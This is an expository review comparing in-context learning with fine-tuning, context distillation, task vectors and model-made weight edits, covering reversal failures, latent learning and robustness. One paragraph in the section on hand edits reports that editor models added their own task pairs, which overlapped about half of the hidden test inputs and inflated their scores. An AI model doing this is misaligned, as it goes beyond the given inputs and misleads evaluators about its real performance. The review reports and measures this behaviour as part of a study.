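A reusable update has to give up exactness. Dherin and colleagues take a fixed context and $K$ sample queries, and choose the matrix $M$ that comes closest to the right shift across all of them:

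$$\min_M\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert Mz_k-W\Delta_k\rVert^2$$

For the three queries above, the best $M$ has rows $(0,0)$ and $(2/3,2/3)$. The first two queries get a shift of 0.67 and the third gets 1.33, where all three should get 1.

They tried this in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, fitting $M$ to between 1 and 100 queries and testing it on 100 others. When fitted to only a few queries, $M$ worked well only on those. As the number of fitted queries grew, the error on new queries fell toward the error on the fitted ones, and the model's predictions moved toward those it made with the full context.

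Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fit a constant vector as well as a matrix. The best vector is the average shift over the sample queries. In the small example, adding this average, $(0,1)$, gives the right result for all three queries, which no matrix could do. A vector is therefore enough if a context shifts every query in the same way, and a matrix can capture some of the variation between queries. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, the method can write complex prompts into the weights well enough for the model to generate several tokens without them.

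### Task vectors

Some contexts seem to affect every query in roughly the same way. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a single vector can reproduce most of the effect of a few examples on simple tasks.

To apply their method to the sixteen French pairs, the experimenter writes a prompt containing the pairs, then an unrelated word such as "plum", then an arrow. The arrow's activation, recorded at a middle layer, is the task vector. The experimenter then gives the model only "cheese →" and replaces the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. The vector contains nothing about cheese, and the model can no longer attend to the pairs, so if the model answers *fromage*, the vector must have supplied the task.

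Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and translating single words, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. When the vector replaced the examples, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had reached with the examples in the prompt. With neither, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the vector came from a different task. When the prompt showed verbs being changed to the past tense and the vector came from examples of changing them to "-ing" forms, 95% of the answers were correct "-ing" forms. For two other pairs of tasks, the answers matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

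Todd and colleagues independently found similar vectors in the outputs of particular attention heads and called them function vectors. Dherin and colleagues describe that work as showing that the vectors trigger the task even in contexts unlike the original prompt.

What the vector contains is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, count a vector as successfully formed only if it makes the model nearly as accurate as the full prompt does, and more accurate than it is without examples. Vectors made from long prompts might often fail that test. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and the models probably knew most of those tasks already. Bertsch and colleagues think a model sorts bank messages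 by finding similar ones among a thousand examples in its prompt. If so, a single vector could hardly replace those examples.

### Context distillation

A task vector leaves the weights alone, and someone has to insert it again for every query. Context distillation stores the effect of a prompt by ordinary training. A teacher, which is the original model with the context $C$ in its prompt, answers many queries. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model, gets the queries without the context and learns to give the same output probabilities:

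$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid C,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fine-tuning on the sixteen pairs uses only their sixteen answers. In distillation, the pairs go into the teacher's prompt, and the student can train on any number of other nouns, such as *cheese*, without anyone looking up their French translations, though the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

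In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong tested context distillation on ten tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model. The teacher's prompt contained a task description and four examples, two of which showed wrong answers, while the student saw only the input. Distillation raised the student's score on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student recovered about three quarters of the prompt's benefit while using one-eleventh as many tokens per query. On writing database queries from eight examples, distillation beat direct fine-tuning on the same examples by 9%.

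What the student stores depends on the queries used in distillation. Snell and colleagues trained a student to do one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt, and then reassigned the numbers. When each number had appeared only with inputs from its own task, the student did the task correctly 68% of the time with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. It had mostly learned to identify the task from the type of input instead of the number. When they mixed the inputs during distillation, the figures were 70% and 16%. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) likewise treats distillation from many queries as more robust than distillation from a single query, which can teach the student only how the context affects that query.

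Distillation can also store more than fits in one prompt. Snell and colleagues divided examples among several teacher prompts and trained one student on all of them. The student kept improving beyond the number of examples that the context window could hold. A long document is probably harder to store than a set of examples of one task, because a question might concern any sentence in it, and the student is unlikely to learn a fact that none of its practice queries involves. Chlon and Huang's recall test with GPT-2 suggests that the capacity of the weights may be less of a problem, at least for short texts.

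### Sixteen pairs in a small model

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared most of these methods on the same examples and the same model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters. The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming past tenses, translating English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Each task had sixteen example pairs, 114 to 190 test items and three random splits of the data. The prompt put the word after "Input:" and asked for the answer after "Output:".

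They also gave the small model's weights and the sixteen pairs to a much stronger model, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to edit the weights by hand. The stronger model could run the small model at most fifty times and could not use gradients.

| Method | Weights changed | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen pairs in the prompt | none | 89.3% | 89.1% |
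| Context distillation | nearly all | 88.0% | 61.9% |
| LoRA | 4.5% | 87.9% | 59.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | nearly all | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| Rank-one update, by gradient descent | 0.9% | 88.2% | 48.1% |
| Rank-one updates for each query, averaged | 1.8% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.002% | 88.5% | 13.4% |

With the original wording, the average scores of in-context learning and the four methods that use gradient descent are within 3 points of one another. The differences are larger on individual tasks. On doubling numbers, full fine-tuning scored 99.8% and in-context learning 80.6%. On capitals, in-context learning led 97.0% to 88.6%. The trained models also had some advantage, because Skianis and Likas chose the training settings using 30 additional labeled items, almost twice the number of training pairs.

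Which method scores higher depends on the number of examples, as it did in the larger comparisons. With four pairs, in-context learning scored 77.7% and full fine-tuning 68.1%. With 32 pairs, in-context learning had leveled off at 89.6% and full fine-tuning had reached 90.5%.

Averaging the exact updates of Dherin and colleagues over the sixteen queries worked badly, possibly because averaging weakens each query's update. In the small example, the average of the exact updates for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives each query only half its shift, though another matrix would give both their full shift. Skianis and Likas say that a better implementation might improve the results, and they did not test the method of Mazzawi and colleagues.

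Models with similar accuracy may have learned different things. The models trained by gradient descent gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81 to 83% of test items, but two models that are each right almost nine times in ten will agree on nearly 80% of items just because both are right. When the prompted model was wrong, the trained models gave the same wrong answer only 13 to 18% of the time.

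### When the wording changes

The new wording in the table puts the word after "Q:" and has the model answer after "A:". In-context learning lost almost no points with this wording, while the four trained models lost 26 to 40.

The edits by Claude Fable 5.1 lost the most, and the edited weights show why. In 89 of 138 runs, the strong models' main strategy was to measure the task vector and write it into the small model. The simplest version of this edit uses a few feed-forward units, each of which compares the current activation with a stored key and adds the task vector if they match. The key detects the prompt's wording far better than it detects the task. In the edits that worked this way, the typical activation of the main unit was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. The unit mostly stays off when the prompt contains "Q:" and "A:".

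Leaving out the key doesn't solve the problem, because adding the vector constantly makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When Skianis and Likas wrote a program that did this, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 17.3 to 47.1. A program that used a key left perplexity unchanged and scored 82 to 90% on antonyms, capitals and past tenses. But it scored only 37.5% on translation and almost nothing on arithmetic, where the examples in the prompt gave over 80%. Even on simple tasks, a single averaged task vector can fail to reproduce most of the examples' effect.

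Telling the editor, GPT-6 Astra, about more wordings helped only with those wordings. When it was told that four wordings would count, its edits scored 84.7% on the question-and-answer wording, up from 12.8%, but 20.9% on five wordings it had not seen. On those five, the four gradient-descent methods scored 17.1 to 29.8%, and in-context learning scored 79.9%.

This gap overstates the difference between the methods, because for those five wordings the prompt included sixteen examples in the new wording, while the trained models had seen only the old one. The result reflects a practical advantage of prompts, which are easy to rewrite. It is weaker evidence about which method generalizes better from identical examples.

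The updates were also hard to combine. When one prompt mixed examples from two tasks, the small model averaged 91.0% over both tasks. Fine-tuning on the same mixture gave 82.5 to 83.7%. Adding the weight changes from two separate fine-tuning runs gave only 44.7% with full fine-tuning and 46.7% with LoRA, because the resulting model usually failed at one of the two tasks. These figures come from a single run for each pair of tasks.

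The study provides little evidence about harder learning, because much of what every method had to supply was which task to do. Without examples, the small model scored 0 to 3%, usually because it copied the input, and a single example raised the average to 42.4%. The model is also tiny by current standards. In one run on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with seven tasks that included Pig Latin and naming a word's last letter, in-context learning averaged 84.6%, a rank-one update 82.0% and LoRA 76.9%.

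Another problem with the hand edits is that the editors could already produce the answers without being shown them. In about half of the runs that Skianis and Likas checked, the editor added its own task pairs. Pooled by task and split, these pairs covered a median of 46% of the hidden test inputs. When only the sixteen given pairs were allowed, Gemini 4 Argon's edits scored 85.8%, slightly below fine-tuning, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 92.6% to 81.0%. This doesn't affect the comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent, since neither used an editor.

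## Which lets a model draw more from new facts?

A model that learns to name capitals from sixteen pairs already knows the capitals, so it mostly learns from the pairs which task to do. With a new fact, the model has to learn the content itself from the examples, and may then need it to answer questions the examples don't cover. For example, someone who hears that Ben is Anna's teacher can also say who Ben's pupil is. Models can usually make this kind of inference when the sentence is in the prompt, but often fail after fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning has done better than prompting at working out one hidden fact from thousands of separate observations, but in that comparison the prompted model had far fewer examples and could not reason in writing. Much of fine-tuning's weakness disappears if the model first writes out what follows from the new facts and is then trained on those conclusions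 too.

### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a name and a description that fits nobody else. One of them is Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 such facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Then they asked about every fact in both orders, using new wordings. The table shows how often the largest model gave exactly the right answer:

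| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros alone don't rule out some learning, because the right name could have become more probable without becoming the top answer. But Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random name from the training data in any of twelve fine-tuning runs. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more probable on average.

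Accuracy in the reversed order stayed near zero across different training settings and model sizes, even when the training data included other facts in both orders or the dataset grew to 40,000 documents. In a separate experiment with questions and answers, Llama-1 models scored above 80% in the trained order and below 7% in the reverse.

GPT-4 shows the same pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

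The training loss helps explain the failure. If $A$ is the name and $B$ the description, then training on "A is B" reduces

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(B\mid A)$$

This makes the name more probable at the start of a sentence and the description more probable after the name. A question about who directed the film depends on $p(A\mid B)$, which does not appear in the loss. Bayes' theorem connects the two directions, but a language model uses its weights to compute each probability separately.

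The simplest next-word model is a table with one row of scores for each preceding item. Training on "$A$ is $B$" changes only the row for $A$. With four names and four descriptions, the probability of the description given the name can rise from 25% to nearly 100%, while the probability of the name given the description stays at 25%. A transformer uses the same weights for all inputs, so an update could carry over to the reverse direction. This would be reasonable, because people often state a fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update stores information about $B$ in the model's representation of $A$, but not the reverse, because the gradient depends only on predicting $B$ from $A$. They only sketch this explanation and don't test it.

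Other work supports the idea that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned to fill in blanks in text, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions after training with the name first, while Llama answered none. Changing Llama's fine-tuning objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points. So training a model's weights does not always lead to this failure.

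When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size, down to 350 million parameters, reversed it correctly 97 to 100% of the time. The prompt contained three worked reversals and the one relevant fact, so the model didn't have to find that fact among thousands of others. A plausible mechanism is that the model attends from the description in the question to the same description earlier in the prompt and picks up the name from there. Pretraining reinforces this skill, since many documents mention a person and a description in both orders.

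### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison with much larger prompts. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same training set either in its prompt or through 200 to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They then checked which of several possible answers had the highest probability under the model. Apart from the celebrities, which came from Berglund and colleagues, the facts were about invented things such as "femp" and "glon", so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

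| Test | After fine-tuning | With the training set in context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | near zero | near ceiling |
| Reversed comparisons of invented things | lower | somewhat higher |
| Syllogisms | above chance | much higher |
| Hierarchy: rephrased facts | good | slightly higher |
| Hierarchy: reversals | above chance | clearly higher |
| Hierarchy: syllogisms | lower | clearly higher |
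| Hierarchy: new categories | low | hardly higher |

The most dramatic result, on celebrities, overstates what fine-tuning failed to learn. The model chose among four names and scored near zero, while guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The test asked about celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions in the training data. Other celebrities appeared in both orders, so the model had learned to produce their names after a description, and it preferred those names whatever the question. The score therefore reflects a bias that fine-tuning added as well as an inference that the model failed to make.

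The comparisons of invented things were 100 simple statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different opening phrases. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more". In-context learning's lead was smaller here, probably because the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use. In-context accuracy on the celebrity test also fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense words. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that in-context learning of artificial grammars did worst on rare tokens.

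For the syllogisms, a training example might state that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The test named only troff and yomp, and the model had to pick the correct relation, "all troff are yomp", from six statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms resemble word association. A model trained on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may find "all X include Z" more probable without using logic. Most syllogism forms don't allow this shortcut, and in-context learning did much better overall.

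The hierarchy was closer to real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects and their properties, replaced the content words with nonsense words ("gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals), and wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents about them. The wrong answers were hard to rule out because each was true of something else in the hierarchy.

Fine-tuning did reverse some facts in this dataset, which qualifies the finding of Berglund and colleagues. If the documents say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds through their shared properties. A fact about an isolated celebrity offers no such shared properties. Making this connection is closer to association than to logic, and in-context learning still did clearly better.

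For some categories in the hardest test, the training set gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else from it. Neither method did well, so having all the facts in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will chain them together.

The two methods did not always get the same data. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because many facts appeared more than once and the model did worse with longer prompts. Leaving out documents may have removed facts the model needed, but it also made the prompt easier to use, so it is unclear which method this favored. Model size also mattered, since in-context learning with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy test, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and none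 that reason before answering.

They also ran a preliminary experiment on learning a procedure instead of facts. They invented "derivatoids", a set of rules that look like those of calculus but give different results. An exponential $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, $\sin$ becomes "meep", and a product $u\times v$ becomes

$$v\times u+du\times dv$$

where $du$ and $dv$ are the derivatoids of the two parts. So $35^x\times\sin(x)$ turns into $\sin(x)\times 35^x+x^{35}\times\text{meep}(x)$. The model saw some combinations of functions as examples and had to transform others.

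In-context learning did better with few examples but gained little from more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Each method did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. This experiment suggests that in-context learning picked up the procedure from fewer examples, but not that it generalized further than fine-tuning. The scores measured overlap with the right expression, so a partly wrong answer could still get credit.

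### A hidden city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning at one kind of inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The training documents didn't identify City 50337, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from it. When they later asked the model which city it was, without any distances in the prompt, it named the right one 56% of the time. Given a choice of five dishes, with the wrong ones coming from nearby countries, the model also put 57% of its probability on the dish from the right country.

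They tested four other kinds of hidden information:

- the bias of a coin, from single flips
- a function, from inputs and outputs
- an unlabeled mixture of two functions
- the values of eight variables that were each 0 or 1, when the model saw only whether sums of several of them were odd or even

The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all of these tasks, but their performance was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could write down the function $x-1$ about 65% of the time but almost never $x+5$, for which it often answered $x+2$ or $x+3$. Its accuracy on the mixture of functions was poor in absolute terms. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

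For in-context learning, Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, choosing relevant ones where they could. The fine-tuned model was trained on 5,045 examples for each city and 32,000 for the odd-or-even task. Neither model could write out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers did not optimize the prompts. In-context learning failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even task. It scored about 60% on the odd-or-even task, where guessing gives 50%, while the fine-tuned model gave the correct value of a variable about 80% probability. In-context learning beat its baselines on both function tasks and did better than fine-tuning at combining two functions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better on the cities than GPT-3.5 when both had examples in their prompts, but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

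Two hundred examples should have been enough for some of these tasks, so the small number of examples probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that after 200 flips, an ideal observer could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 95% accuracy. The odd-or-even task has eight unknowns, so eight independent sums determine all of them. For instance, if $X_1+X_2+X_3$ is even and $X_1+X_2$ is odd, then $X_3$ must be 1. Two hundred random sums will almost certainly include eight independent ones. Going from 10 to 200 examples also made little or no difference to the scores.

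GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have had most of the information it needed and failed to use it, which Chlon and Huang call decoding loss. It is much less clear that a 2026 model would fail in the same way, since one that reasons before answering could solve the equations step by step. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing this with written reasoning, and they say they are not claiming that fine-tuning does better in general. They use the in-context result mainly to argue that the fine-tuned model must have worked out the hidden fact during training. If GPT-3.5 can't infer the city from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling memorized examples while it answers.

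These results are compatible with the reversal failure, because learning the link lowers the training loss in only one of the two cases. Linking City 50337 to Paris lowers the loss on thousands of training examples by letting the model predict the distances in them. When documents put Daphne Barrington's name first, the model does not lower its loss on them by linking "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" to her. Once the model has connected City 50337 with Paris, it can also use what it already knows about Paris. A question about the local food then runs in the trained direction, from the label to that knowledge.

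One of Treutlein and colleagues' findings does look like a reversal. After training only on outputs given inputs, the model could often find an input that would produce a given output. They suggest this works because the functions are simple and the model learned to invert them in pretraining, whereas nothing in pretraining links a new name to a new description. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues chose an unfamiliar procedure for their derivatoids because a model can seem to learn a new procedure when it has only learned which familiar one to apply.

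The two studies also tested opposite weaknesses. The reversals and syllogisms require a model to draw a conclusion from one or two sentences, which is easy when those sentences are in the prompt. To infer the hidden facts, a model must combine many observations, which GPT-3.5 could not do in a single step from its prompt. A fairer test of the hidden facts would compare a current model reasoning over several thousand observations in its context with the same model fine-tuned on them.

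### Training on the model's own conclusions

Models make some inferences better in context, so Lampinen and colleagues used in-context inference to improve the training data. They had a language model write two kinds of additional material.

The simpler kind starts from a single sentence. The prompt contains a few examples, such as turning "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering", and an instruction to restate a sentence from the training set in similar ways. The other kind relates different documents to each other. The prompt contains the entire training set, followed by one of its documents and an instruction to list everything that follows from that document given the rest. Lampinen and colleagues added all these conclusions to the original training set, fine-tuned the model on the result, and tested it with only the question in the prompt.

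Splitting the documents so that each sentence became a separate training example also helped. If a document states a fact and then restates it, the model can predict the second statement from the text before it, and so learns little from the restatement. When the restatement is a separate example, the model has to predict it from what is stored in its weights. Without the added conclusions, splitting sometimes made fine-tuning worse, so Lampinen and colleagues used whole documents for the ordinary fine-tuning on the hierarchy.

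With the added conclusions, fine-tuning came close to in-context learning on the celebrities and beat it on the invented comparisons and the syllogisms. On the hierarchy, it beat in-context learning in many cases and improved even on rephrased facts that required no new inference. The new categories remained hard. Conclusions that drew on the whole training set generally helped most, but only by a small margin.

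Training on a model's own inferences can beat having the facts in the prompt, even though the inferences add no new facts. This is consistent with the bound from Chlon and Huang. When the facts fit in the prompt, fine-tuning can win by as much as the prompted model fails to use them, and a model searching a long prompt full of nonsense words may miss a lot. With the added inferences, the model can deal with one sentence or one document at a time. Training also makes the nonsense words more familiar, which Lampinen and colleagues think may account for part of the lead. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, so the bound doesn't strictly apply there.

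The method uses a lot of computation before the model answers any questions. If the 2,200 documents of the hierarchy averaged 100 tokens, the model would process about 220,000 tokens for each document, or 484 million in total. One pass of fine-tuning over the original set would process only 220,000. Storing the keys and values of the shared part of the prompt would avoid most of this computation.

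A more serious objection is that the examples in the single-sentence prompt include reversals, which several of the tests measure. The researchers knew which inferences would be useful. The prompt that uses the whole training set is more general, but someone who doesn't know what users will ask still has to hope that the model writes down the right conclusions.

The results on procedures are also less encouraging. With eight training examples, fine-tuning on derivatoids worked better when each answer began with a program-written remark such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function." Similar remarks written by a language model did not help, and neither did placing the remark after the answer. The benefit may therefore come from the model writing a line of reasoning before it answers, rather than from better knowledge in its weights.

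Similar ideas have worked elsewhere. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Given the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversals than ordinary ones. This method requires no inference by a model, but it helps only with questions of order. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) proposed deductive closure training, in which a model generates deductions from its training documents and then learns from them.

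*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tested the idea at about the same time as Lampinen and colleagues, using more natural material. The researchers invented plausible news about mathematics, programming, scientific discoveries, leaderboards and events, and asked questions that a model could answer only if it had understood the news. Models did much worse after ordinary fine-tuning on the news than with the news in the prompt. The researchers then had the model produce paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers from the news, and trained it on these without the news in context, a form of context distillation. Training on the self-made questions and answers improved learning significantly.

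Park and colleagues also found that the model learned the news less well when the training text contained the news itself, followed by paraphrases or questions about it. They call this contextual shadowing. It fits with Lampinen and colleagues' results from splitting documents, and with Uzunoglu and colleagues' argument that a model stores less in its weights when the context already contains what it needs. So this remedy should work better when the training examples leave out the source text.

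### Facts a model can recite but not use

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that reversals are one case of a wider problem. They claim that training by gradient descent mostly fails to produce latent learning, which means learning something that is of no use at the time but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they went straight to the right places.

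They illustrate the claim with what they expect from a model that has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on questions in the same direction:

| Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | right |
| Who did Plato teach? | right |
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | wrong |

The model has the fact and can reverse it when it is in the prompt, but can't do both together.

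To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch, which let them control everything the models had seen. One dataset contained 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The models saw the full definition of every codebook and many messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks certain symbols never appeared in a message. The trained models could recite these definitions, and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. When the definition was not in the prompt, their accuracy on those symbols was close to zero.

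Another dataset contained 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the training sequences paired a fact with its reverse. The models had plenty of evidence that facts can be reversed, but still almost completely failed to reverse the remaining 200. This is stronger evidence than the original celebrity experiment, which included only 30 facts in both orders. But these were small models trained on artificial data, and a large pretrained model has more ways to connect one fact with another.

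Associations also helped on an enlarged version of the nonsense hierarchy, where the models reversed facts fairly well when related things shared many properties. When Lampinen and colleagues chose questions and wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, the models could no longer use shared properties to find the answer, and accuracy dropped. The researchers suspect that models in some earlier studies also relied on such associations to make inferences from scattered training documents.

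Their remedy is to put the relevant training document back into the context. During training and testing, they gave the model at least one document with the needed information, usually along with irrelevant ones. With this help, the model nearly solved the codebook and reversal tasks. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit, and neither did training on more text. In a maze task modeled on the rat experiments, retrieved memories helped agents reach objects that had never been a goal in training, but the agents still did much worse than on familiar goals.

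A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training sequences that showed a fact and its reverse together, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. Accuracy on the codebooks was about 6% without comparable sequences. Large language models get this practice from ordinary text, which often uses the same information more than once.

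In these experiments the researchers chose the right document, but a real system would have to find it. Finding it can be hard when the question shares few words with the document, or when the answer depends on several documents. Training a model on its own conclusions avoids the search, but someone has to predict which conclusions will matter. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to work best together. A company could, for example, train a model on the obvious consequences of its product manuals and retrieve the manuals for unusual questions.

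## Which holds up better when the test differs from the examples?

Neither method has consistently done better on test cases that differ from the examples. In the most closely matched comparison, fine-tuned models did as well as prompted models of the same size, or better. In-context learning did better in another comparison, on tasks with a hidden shortcut, though researchers may have stopped fine-tuning too early. The result can change with model size, training length, and when during training researchers test the model.

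Reversals and syllogisms, where in-context learning did better, test what a model can conclude from a fact. When a model learns a task instead, it may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answers in the examples without being the reason for them. Word overlap can be such a cue when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog slept on the sofa" implies "the dog slept", and in many collections of such pairs, a second sentence that only repeats words from the first usually does follow. But "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", although both sentences contain exactly the same words. A model that relies on word overlap can do well in-distribution and fail on pairs like this one.

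### Question answering on unfamiliar text

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) argued early on that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning. They tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Except in zero-shot tests, every model learned the task from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, either through training or from examples in its prompt. The researchers tested each model on SQuAD and on 15 other datasets, whose passages came from sources such as Amazon reviews, medical articles and English exams in China.

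Almost every model scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, the SQuAD score largely predicted the average score elsewhere. Awadalla and colleagues use this trend as a baseline and measure how far a model is above it:

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{score elsewhere}-\text{trend}(\text{score on SQuAD})$$

Suppose fully fine-tuned models that score 70 on SQuAD average 45 elsewhere. A prompted model that scores 70 on SQuAD and 52 elsewhere has an effective robustness of 7 points. A fine-tuned model that scores 90 and 60 does better on both but may have no effective robustness, because 60 may be the average for fine-tuned models that score 90 on SQuAD.

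Prompted models were well above the trend, with or without examples, so in-context learning lost less performance when the data changed. However, the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best model with examples in its prompt, and over 10 points better on SQuAD. On SearchQA, one of the 15 datasets, most prompted models had no advantage in robustness, except GPT-J and the largest model, OPT-175B.

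The prompted and fine-tuned models also differed in ways other than the method. The prompted models had up to 175 billion parameters, while Mosbach and colleagues note that the fine-tuned ones had at most 1.5 billion. The fully fine-tuned models trained on all of SQuAD, while the prompted ones saw only a few examples. Most fine-tuned models had only one training run.

The amount of data alone could explain much of the difference. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 examples, more examples raised the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. Models given no examples were also robust, and they had no chance to specialize in SQuAD. So the robustness may come largely from the pretrained model, which a few examples change less than a large training set does.

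With few training examples, models fine-tuned to write out the answer were more robust than models fine-tuned with a new output layer to mark the answer in the passage. LoRA and similar methods made no noticeable difference to robustness, and neither did two training methods designed to improve it.

### The same models on a test of word overlap

Mosbach and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. Each model got 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, two datasets of sentence pairs, either in its prompt or as training data. The out-of-distribution test used part of the challenge dataset HANS, where the two sentences in each pair have high word overlap. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs, so a model that always predicts implication when overlap is high scores 50%.

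Fine-tuning made 40 passes over the examples. With both methods, the model's answer was whichever of "Yes" and "No" it gave more probability, so fine-tuning needed no new output layer. The researchers repeated each test with ten random draws of examples.

Fine-tuning also produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and someone has to choose one. The table shows fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The "same source" columns use the checkpoint that did best on other pairs from the dataset the examples came from. The "HANS" columns use the checkpoint that did best on HANS itself.

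| Model size | RTE, chosen on same source | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on same source | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning never trailed by more than 2 points. But its lead at 6.7 billion parameters is less impressive because the prompted model of that size was close to guessing. Neither method made these models reliable on HANS. With RTE examples, the fine-tuned model averaged about 62%, and the best prompted model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 60.5%.

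Comparing models of different sizes could have favored either method. With RTE examples, and with checkpoints chosen on the same source, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points but lost to the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model by 3. A much larger model might have changed the result again, but Mosbach and colleagues did not have the computing power to test OPT-175B. They cite an earlier study by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3, prompted with MNLI examples, scored 75.3% out of distribution. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 56.7% when prompted with MNLI examples.

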